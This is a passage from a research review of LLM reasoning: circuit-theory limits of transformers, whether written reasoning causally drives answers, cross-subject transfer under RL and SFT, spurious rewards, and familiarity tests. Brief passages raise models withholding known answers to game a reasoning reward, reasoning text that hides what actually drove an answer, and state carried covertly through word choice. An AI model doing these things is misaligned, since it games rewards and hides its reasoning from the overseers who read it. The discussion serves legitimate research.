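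The result in the last row of the table depends on a transformer simulating a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols while moving along a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the symbol written and the direction of movement, but it never stores the tape. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) summarises the method, the transformer adds up the past movements to find the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote there.

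Merrill and Sabharwal make four assumptions for this construction. The transformer's numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so that it can represent positions. Each attention head gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest. A position can't attend to itself, and the normalisation step is slightly more flexible than the usual one. The upper limits in the table don't need the last three assumptions. *Let Me Think!* (2025) also applies a version of the one-pass limit to ordinary softmax attention, which spreads weight over many tokens, and concludes that transformers probably can't tell in one pass whether two points in a large network are connected.

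Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different construction. Their transformer simulates a circuit one gate at a time, writing each gate's output as a token. It works with a fixed number of bits of precision, but needs different weights for each input length.

Fixed precision also lets us prove the benefit of written steps without relying on an unproved conjecture. With enough written steps, a fixed-precision transformer can tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. It can't do this in one pass, because one pass can compute only what shallow circuits without MAJORITY gates can, and mathematicians have proved that such circuits can't solve this problem.

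These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also concern exact solutions for inputs of every length, so a model that falls short of that standard could still be right on nearly every problem people give it. Even so, they refute the argument that a system can't carry out a long calculation because it produces only one token at a time.

### Whether the conjectures still stand

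When precision grows with length, the benefit of written steps does depend on conjectures. For the cups, the conjecture is that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates can solve. In 1986, Barrington proved that shallow circuits can turn any problem in NC¹ into a problem about rearranging five items. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹.

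In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even the weaker claim that TC⁰ is smaller than P as an open question. Mathematicians were not close to proving it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that no strong lower bounds are known even for threshold circuits of depth three.

AI systems proved several major results in complexity theory that November, but the most relevant ones concern questions other than whether P equals TC⁰. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof separates two classes of algebraic circuits, which compute by addition and multiplication. These may be much weaker than ordinary circuits, and Fortnow sees no technique in the proof that would separate the traditional classes. Faisal reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) that another proof included a lower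 bound for ordinary circuits that grows as n times a power of log n. Separating P from TC⁰ would require a problem in P that no circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve.

Researchers disagree about how soon the larger questions will be resolved. After that week's results, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far", while Fortnow considered the problem far out of reach. But such a proof wouldn't settle the question for transformers, because TC⁰ could equal P even if P ≠ NP.

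### Loops and hidden states

The one-pass limit depends on a fixed number of layers, so a different architecture could avoid it without written reasoning. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers several times before producing a token. If each loop did one round of pairing, 20 loops would be enough for a million cup swaps, with no additional weights.

Hidden-state reasoning still works in successive steps, but at each step the model feeds the list of numbers from its final layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A list of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, so it could keep several possible solutions open where a written word might commit the model to one. These figures don't show how much of that capacity a trained model can use.

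Both designs have drawbacks. Looping takes more computation for every token. An ordinary transformer can train on all the tokens of a document in parallel, because the text already exists, whereas a hidden-state model has to compute each state before it can compute the next. Existing text also provides no examples of good hidden states. And people can't read a hidden state of 4,000 numbers the way they can read written steps.

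A looped transformer can train with the same next-token loss as GPT-2 and generate text the same way while doing far more sequential computation for each token.

### What the format allows and what training teaches

The theorems apply to every setting of the weights, so a base model and its post-trained version have the same theoretical limits if they share an architecture and write the same number of steps. Writing steps doesn't require reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to do it by next-token prediction on worked examples, and they cite research from 2022 in which the instruction "let's think step by step" was enough to improve a model's answers.

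Ordinary text is a poor guide to how many steps a model should write, though, because people leave out the steps they do in their heads or on scrap paper. A model that learns to predict their writing will tend to leave out those steps too, and then has to produce in one pass a result that took the writer many steps. If solutions that include the missing steps are right more often, reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes those solutions more likely, regardless of how much people usually write.

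Training can also teach a model where extra steps are useful, as the earlier experiments with the word "Wait" suggested. Long solutions need reliable steps because small errors compound, so much of what training adds may be the reliability to use a format the model already had.

But rewarding correct answers encourages useful reasoning steps only when those steps make correct answers more likely. If a model can learn to answer in one pass, it can get the reward no matter what it writes beforehand.

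### Whether the written steps do the work

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether models use the reasoning they write during RLVR. They started with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters) and a 3B Llama 3.2 model. The main results come from the 3B Qwen model on 40 puzzles and calculations, chosen because the model could solve some but not all of the problems.

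Their first measure, causal importance, tests how far the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave after all T tokens. They then calculate

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

The sum runs over every cut-off point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and increases as they move apart.

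Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 95% no matter where the researchers cut off its reasoning. Its score is zero, because the reasoning didn't change the probability. If the probability is 20% for the first half of the reasoning and 95% for the rest, the score is 0.17 (using natural logarithms). But if it rises from 20% to 95% after only a tenth of the reasoning, and the model spends the rest checking its work, the score is 0.03. A low score can therefore mean that the answer was already likely before the model wrote any reasoning, or that it became likely early and the model kept writing.

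The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning supports the answer by itself. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if GPT-4o mini's two answers match and 0 otherwise. A low score shows that a reader needs the question to follow the reasoning, which makes the reasoning harder to check, but the original model may still have used it to reach its answer.

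RLVR improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes and equations that led to the answer. When transforming a grid of numbers, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

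Yu and colleagues tested whether the models needed the reasoning by training copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies did about as well as the models that wrote reasoning, averaging 5 points higher. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the models that wrote reasoning did 18 points better. This comparison is stronger evidence than the low scores because it doesn't depend on where in the text a model's answer becomes fixed.

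Circuit theory would predict some of the results. Rotating a grid of numbers and counting the 1s in a binary number were among the tasks with scores near zero. Neither task needs a long chain of steps, because each number in a rotated grid comes from one known place in the original, and a shallow threshold circuit can count 1s in parallel.

Other tasks with scores near zero included small sudokus and problems from the board game Go, where working through possibilities in sequence should help more. Yu and colleagues took eight low-scoring tasks and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then applied RLVR:

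| Examples of reasoning before RLVR | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of them. Written reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but the model had not learned a useful way to write it from reinforcement learning alone. It learned one from next-token training on a few dozen examples, and reinforcement learning then made it rely on that way of reasoning more.

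Yu and colleagues also tried rewarding causal importance or sufficiency directly, without examples. Rewarding either one generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. They checked that the model wasn't copying the question into its reasoning to make the reasoning look self-contained. But a model could also earn the causal-importance reward by holding back an answer it already knew, and the roughly unchanged accuracy doesn't rule this out.

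### When the text has to carry the computation

There is most reason to trust written reasoning when a problem needs more sequential steps than the model can do in one pass. A model that tracks the cups through a list too long for its layers has to carry intermediate results in the tokens it writes, so changing one of the cup orders it wrote should change the final answer.

However, the theorems require only that the tokens carry information, which needn't match what a reader would take them to mean. A model could in principle keep track of the cups through its choice of synonyms. Li and colleagues mention experiments in which example solutions with wrong steps still improved a model's answers, so reasoning text can be useful without correctly explaining how to reach the answer.

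Written reasoning can affect a model's answer while omitting something else that affects it. Yu and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which models' reasoning left out information that had driven the final answer. This could happen through the attention heads described earlier, which make models follow a user's suggested answer. Those heads could carry a hint directly to the answer while the model writes algebra that never mentions it. Cutting the algebra short might also change the answer, so a high score for causal importance wouldn't reveal the omission.

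Nearly all of Yu and colleagues' evidence comes from small models on short puzzles, many of which a model can learn to solve in one pass. Larger models working on long proofs or programs probably depend more on what they write. But Lindsey reported gains in unwritten reasoning for Claude Mythos 5.2, which suggest less dependence, because a model that can do more in one pass needs to write out its intermediate results for fewer problems.

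## Transfer between subjects

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained and tested models on the same subject, usually mathematics. Post-training would add much more if practice in mathematics also made a model better at biology or programming. To test for this transfer, researchers measure a model's performance on one subject before and after training it on another, and check that any gain isn't due only to answer format.

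Testing whether training improves a model's ability to combine subjects requires a different experiment. Suppose some questions require one step of physics and one of history, and a model gets the physics step right 60% of the time and the history step 50%. If the steps are independent, it should answer 30% of these questions correctly. If training raises the separate rates to 80% and 70%, the joint score should rise to 56% even if the model is no better at combining the subjects. A joint score above 56% would be evidence that it had become better at combining them.

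### Gains in subjects the models didn't practise

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues reported some of the largest transfer effects in *REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduces a library of more than 100 puzzle generators with programs that check the answers. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, each on one category of puzzle. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Some scores fell slightly, including those on ARC grid puzzles after training on algebra or games.

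Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points, but in a separate test it raised the score on a game the model had not practised only from 0% to 3.3%. This is hard to explain as transfer of a skill, because practice at games should help with another game at least as much as with algebra. Something more general probably improved, possibly answer formatting, since the training included a small reward for correctly formatted answers.

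Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other subjects, though less on the harder mathematics and code tests. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program does without running it) improved little unless the model had been trained on those subjects. Models trained on all six subjects together did about as well in each subject as models trained on that subject alone, or better.

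Their explanation is that models learn a great deal of mathematics, code and science from pretraining text, and almost any reinforcement learning can draw out that knowledge, whereas less familiar subjects still have to be learned. Their pass@k results partly support this. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version after 64 attempts. On logic puzzles they had generated, the trained models kept their lead. But the 32-billion-parameter base model never caught up on AIME, so familiarity with a subject isn't the only factor.

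Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar asymmetry with Qwen3-4B-Base, which they trained on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects:

| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 36–42 | 8–11 | 20–22 | 2–3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
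| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

Training on logic raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics, so most of the gain on this test didn't depend on practising mathematics. The science scores are even weaker evidence of transfer. The test, GPQA, offers four choices per question, so guessing would score 25%. A model that scores 10% is probably failing to give its answer in the required form, and this one still scored below chance after training on mathematics.

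The order of training also mattered. In a separate evaluation, whose scores aren't comparable with those in the table, training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order gave 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science. Later training can therefore undo much of what a model learned earlier, at least as measured by these tests. Mixing the subjects avoided some of the damage. Training on mathematics, science and logic together gave 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone.

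*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) concluded that mathematics training helps with puzzles and hurts coding. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, its average score rose from 9.1% to 24.1% on puzzles and fell from 67.5% to 60.6% on code. The code average combines HumanEval, where the score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, and MBPP, where it fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests ask for short Python programs, so the model probably didn't become both much better and much worse at programming. The two tests used different prompts, and Li and colleagues found that a mismatch between training and test templates can severely lower scores.

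Mathematics training raised the score on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, from 0.3% to 21.5%. But training on code raised it to 31.2%, and the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 31.5% before either kind of training, so the base model was probably failing to follow the instructions. The other puzzle test, about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, is better evidence of transfer. Mathematics training raised that score from 17.9% to 26.7%, while the instruction-tuned version started at only 10.1%. Training on these puzzles also raised the base model's score on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 56.4% to 68.4%.

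### Rewards that teach nothing about mathematics

Rewards for wrong answers can raise a mathematics score, as practice in another subject can. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding responses at random by 21.4, and rewarding any response that put something in the answer box by 13.8.

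With these false signals, the scores of Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly rose only slightly or fell. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, the alternatives to correct rewards changed Qwen's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

A random reward gives good and bad solutions the same average advantage, so any gain from it needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues identified a habit that training could have amplified, which they call code reasoning: the model writes Python as part of its solution without running it. About 65% of its solutions did this before training, and those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with false rewards raised the share to about 90% or higher. At the original success rates, an increase from 65% to 90% would add only about 8 points to accuracy, and using code every time would add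 11.5. The change of habit can therefore explain only about half of the gain from random rewards, unless the model also became better at one or both kinds of solution.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. In a later version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues argue that the amplification comes from GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, because this limit favours behaviour that is already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that Qwen had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review that considers the question open, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the false rewards switch the model from reasoning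 to recalling stored answers.

Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues reported that training with random rewards improved scores on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly after midtraining began, on the same solutions with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the solutions, its score rose by 13.7 points on average and the earlier checkpoint's by 2.9. The difference must come from what the models had already learned.

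Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens, which left nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised a checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training can't have taught the model arithmetic, because it contained none, so it must have made existing abilities easier to use. But the instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so part of the gain may have come from formatting answers correctly.

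These findings weaken the evidence for transfer into mathematics. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, and Cheng and colleagues used it as one of their two models. The same model also improved at mathematics when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers, so a gain in mathematics after practice at logic doesn't show that logic taught the model anything useful for mathematics. Random rewards would be a good control for such experiments. Another control, which takes less compute, is to give the base model a few worked examples in the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat this baseline.

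### Imitation and reinforcement compared

Many researchers expect transfer to come from reinforcement learning rather than SFT. The slogan for this view comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested changed rules within a task, not transfer between subjects. In one task, a card game, models had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, models trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT.

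The model that scored 1.3% seems to have still been following the old rule, and changing the SFT data can prevent that. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the failure to training on one fixed set of instructions. When the examples included varied instructions and written reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did compare transfer between subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics questions in two ways. SFT used full solutions from a larger model, and reinforcement learning used only the correct answers. These are the averages over four tests in each group:

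| Tests | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and factual judgement | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

In science and planning, SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning. In code and medicine, SFT lowered the scores and reinforcement learning raised them. The biggest difference is in the last row. In HaluEval, one of the tests in that row, the model has to judge whether a text contains invented information, answering yes or no. The SFT model scored 2.3%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably wasn't giving a readable answer.

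Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that such damage can be temporary. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, transfer was weak and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, most had risen above the base model's. LiveCodeBench went from 37.5% to 55.1%, GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3% and HaluEval from 54.7% to 72.8%. Responses first became very long, then shortened as accuracy recovered. The training also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

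Ren and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a shared method can transfer. They trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, the arithmetic game described earlier, which contains no science or programming. GPQA rose to 53.0% and LiveCodeBench to 43.8%. Training on short solutions to real mathematics problems, with the long reasoning removed, raised them only to 48.3% and 40.3%. Those short solutions also taught the model to finish with a clear answer, so format can't easily explain why Countdown training did better. Unlike the short solutions, the Countdown solutions included trying an approach, checking it and going back. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, training on the short mathematics solutions did better. The effect was also smaller in an 8-billion-parameter model, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits.

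The amount of training data complicates the comparison too. In November 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning usually trains on many solutions per problem, while SFT uses one. With Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average of 12 general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower. But SFT on about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used, scored about the same as reinforcement learning, even though some 98,000 of those solutions ended in wrong answers.

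They used another language model to label the methods in these solutions and found 138. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often and more successfully on the general tests, which also suggests that methods transfer between subjects. Some of the average gain probably has a simpler cause. The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten choices would score about 10%, and it scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning. That test contributes about 3 of the 10 points of average gain.

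The best SFT result beat reinforcement learning, and it came from a mixture in which the model already trained with reinforcement learning had written 90% of the solutions. Next-token prediction can therefore teach skills that transfer, but in this experiment most of the training text was a product of reinforcement learning. Training only on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B worked less well.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, measured the effect of each stage in turn. They made false conjectures by deleting one condition from a true theorem, then trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples, which a program checked. SFT came first and reinforcement learning second:

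| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding counterexamples | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Recognising true theorems | 27% | 0% | 65% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83% | 82% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |

(The first two rows are from one training run and the last two are averages over four, all with a reward that gave no partial credit.)

After supervised fine-tuning on only false statements, the model also offered counterexamples to true theorems. Reinforcement learning corrected this, even though it too used only false statements. The reward scored giving up no lower than a wrong counterexample, so the model learned to give up when it couldn't find a correct one. A reward that gave partial credit for near misses penalised giving up and corrected the behaviour much less.

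Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that much of the jump on MATH-500 came from learning the answer format. They rely instead on GSM8K, where the original model already formatted its answers properly and only reinforcement learning improved the score. This is a sensible control, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because supervised fine-tuning took under five minutes on 1,000 examples, while reinforcement learning took about nine hours on 3,506 problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so the result shows transfer between kinds of mathematical task, not between subjects.

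Software errors have also distorted the wider dispute. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that seemed to beat supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning only because of bugs in the training software. After researchers fixed the bugs, this simple two-step sequence worked best.

### Questions that need two subjects at once

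The studies above score each subject separately, so they can't show whether a model combines what it knows from both. As with the separately trained mathematical skills described earlier, a model may improve in both subjects without learning to use them together.

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B to write and run Python programs while solving mathematics problems, then tested it on questions from other subjects, including physics, biology and business. Many of these questions require both knowledge of the subject and a correct program. On a set of mixed questions from the web, the developer's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.4% without Python and 52.3% with it. The model trained to use Python on mathematics problems scored 73.6%.

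The result shows that skill with a tool can transfer, but a higher score could come entirely from better programs. In one of the paper's examples, a program gets the chemistry wrong when calculating the pressure of nitric oxide after a reaction reaches equilibrium. It solves its equation correctly, but it uses pressures in torr with a constant that is usually defined for pressures in atmospheres. It therefore calculates that the pressure falls from 43 torr to about 37, when it should rise to about 265.

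Researchers could use questions like this to test how well a model combines chemistry with programming. They could ask it to set up the equation without solving it, and separately to solve an equation they supply. Comparing those two success rates with the success rate on whole questions, before and after training, would show whether the model had become better at combining the two subjects or only better at one of them.

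## Tests that separate understanding from familiar text

An ordinary test can't show whether a model understands a question or is predicting the answer from surface patterns, because either can produce the right answer when the question is familiar. Researchers need versions of a problem that are equally hard but differ in familiarity. They can compare problems that have common answers with problems that have rare ones, change the names or wording, use rules that rarely appear in the training data, or set problems that nobody had solved when training ended.

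To judge post-training, researchers also need to know how it changes the gap between a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar problems. Suppose a base model scores 80% on familiar problems and 40% on unfamiliar ones, and training raises these scores to 95% and 90%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 5. Part of this decrease is automatic because no score can exceed 100%, so researchers also need to give the trained model a harder test.

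### Common answers and rare ones

*Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with a single correct answer, where it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

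GPT-4 had similar trouble with rare tasks. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32 to get 622.4, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The second calculation is no harder, but the first is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is very common on the internet.

A model can make these errors even when it has worked on the problem. Suppose the correct word is "casks", and the model's rough decoding favours it over "tasks" by 20 to 1, but "tasks" is 100 times more common in that position. Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 1 for "tasks", the wrong word. If the model decodes each letter carefully and raises the evidence for "casks" to 10,000 to 1, the combined odds become 100 to 1 for "casks". People also rely on what is likely when they read smudged handwriting. The errors show that the model's decoding is unreliable enough for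 familiarity to override it.

Better reasoning should therefore weaken the effect but may not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% on the most likely messages and 47% on the least likely. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but the gap between its best and worst results was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

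OpenAI's o1 did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at putting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse order. When the coded messages were less likely pieces of text, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 letters than a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online. It also used far more tokens to make acronyms from the second letters of words than to make ordinary acronyms, even though it got the rarer task right 99.9% of the time.

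GPT-4 had already been through post-training, and o1 probably differs from it in more than reinforcement learning, so these results don't measure what post-training changed. They do show that a strong preference for familiar text can remain after training for reasoning.

More recent cipher experiments haven't covered the strongest current models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts describing a general strategy helped models most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the prompts explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, November 2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, yet each model favoured some over others. The experiment measured preference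 rather than accuracy, but such a preference could produce the errors seen in GPT-4 and o1.

### The same problem with new names

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested familiarity using the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles and 12 questions about each. They made ten fictional versions of every article by replacing its names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the new versions coherent, so that if an article gave the numbers of dead and injured, they still added up to the total.

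All nine models did worse on the fictional versions when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. The models rarely gave the answer from the real article, so they weren't simply recalling it.

Questions that only required finding a stated fact point to a partial explanation. These are the changes in score, in points, for three of the models:

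| Type of question | OLMo 3 7B Think | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, answer changed | −8.1 | −7.8 | −7.0 |
| Finding a fact, answer changed | −9.3 | −6.0 | −7.0 |
| Reasoning, answer unchanged | −3.2 | −6.0 | −3.3 |
| Finding a fact, answer unchanged | −1.6 | −0.3 | −2.2 |

The models' scores fell about as much on finding facts as on reasoning, but only when the answer was new. When the answer stayed the same, they found it almost as often, although the rest of the article was just as fictional. Much of the drop may come from having to write an unfamiliar name or number, as with GPT-4's unlikely messages. That can't explain the whole drop, because reasoning scores also fell somewhat when the answer stayed the same. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 lost about as much as the instruction-following version, so training it to reason at length didn't visibly reduce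 the drop.

Reasoning models have done slightly better than other models on tests that reword problems. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on differently worded versions of mathematical theorems. On hard theorems, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were the least sensitive to wording, at 17.3% and 17.6% on the paper's measure. DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1, came next at 19.9%. The gap is small, and on easier theorems reasoning made no consistent difference.

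*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that distilled reasoning models choose strategies partly based on irrelevant features of the wording. Whether the reasoning started with "Let" or "To" could change its structure, length and accuracy. The models had learned to reason at length, but they did not always recognise when they needed to. They reasoned too little about questions such as 6 + 3 in base seven, where the familiar answer is 9 but the correct one is 12.

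### Languages and games with unfamiliar rules

Programming languages that almost nobody uses provide a harder test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones, which people invent mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. The models received full documentation for each language.

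| Language | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

No model solved a problem above the easiest of four levels in any esoteric programming language. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra present this as a failure to generalise beyond the training data. But the inventors of these languages designed them to be awkward, so programming in them is harder as well as less familiar. Scores across the esoteric languages also don't rise consistently with the number of code repositories. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer repositories than Brainfuck.

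In a later experiment, described in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let coding agents edit files and run programs while working on problems in four of the languages. GPT-5.4 had previously scored at most 11.2% in any of them, but with these tools it solved 99.7% of the problems, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026). Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes another program. An agent can solve the problem in a language it knows well, then use that solution to generate code in the unfamiliar one.

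The low scores in the first experiment therefore showed that GPT-5.4 had trouble writing the algorithms directly in a strange notation, not that it lacked them. Tools alone weren't enough, though, since Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3% with a similar setup.

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none, OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% in early 2025, and scores rose sharply from November 2025. The paper concludes that the ability to solve these puzzles was new and not latent in earlier models. However, older models that scored near zero might still solve some puzzles if given thousands of attempts. The timing of the rise fits the spread of reinforcement learning for reasoning, but newer models also had different pretraining.

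ARC-AGI-3 goes further by not telling the player the rules of its small interactive games. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

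Scores like these are hard to explain by familiar wording, because a player must learn each game from the results of its own moves. It is less clear how much of the rise came from post-training. Once a benchmark is public, developers know what kind of game to prepare for, and practice with similar games could teach a model useful habits of exploration. Astra also scored 100% without further training on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so thirty points depended on how the test connected the model to the games.

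### Long puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

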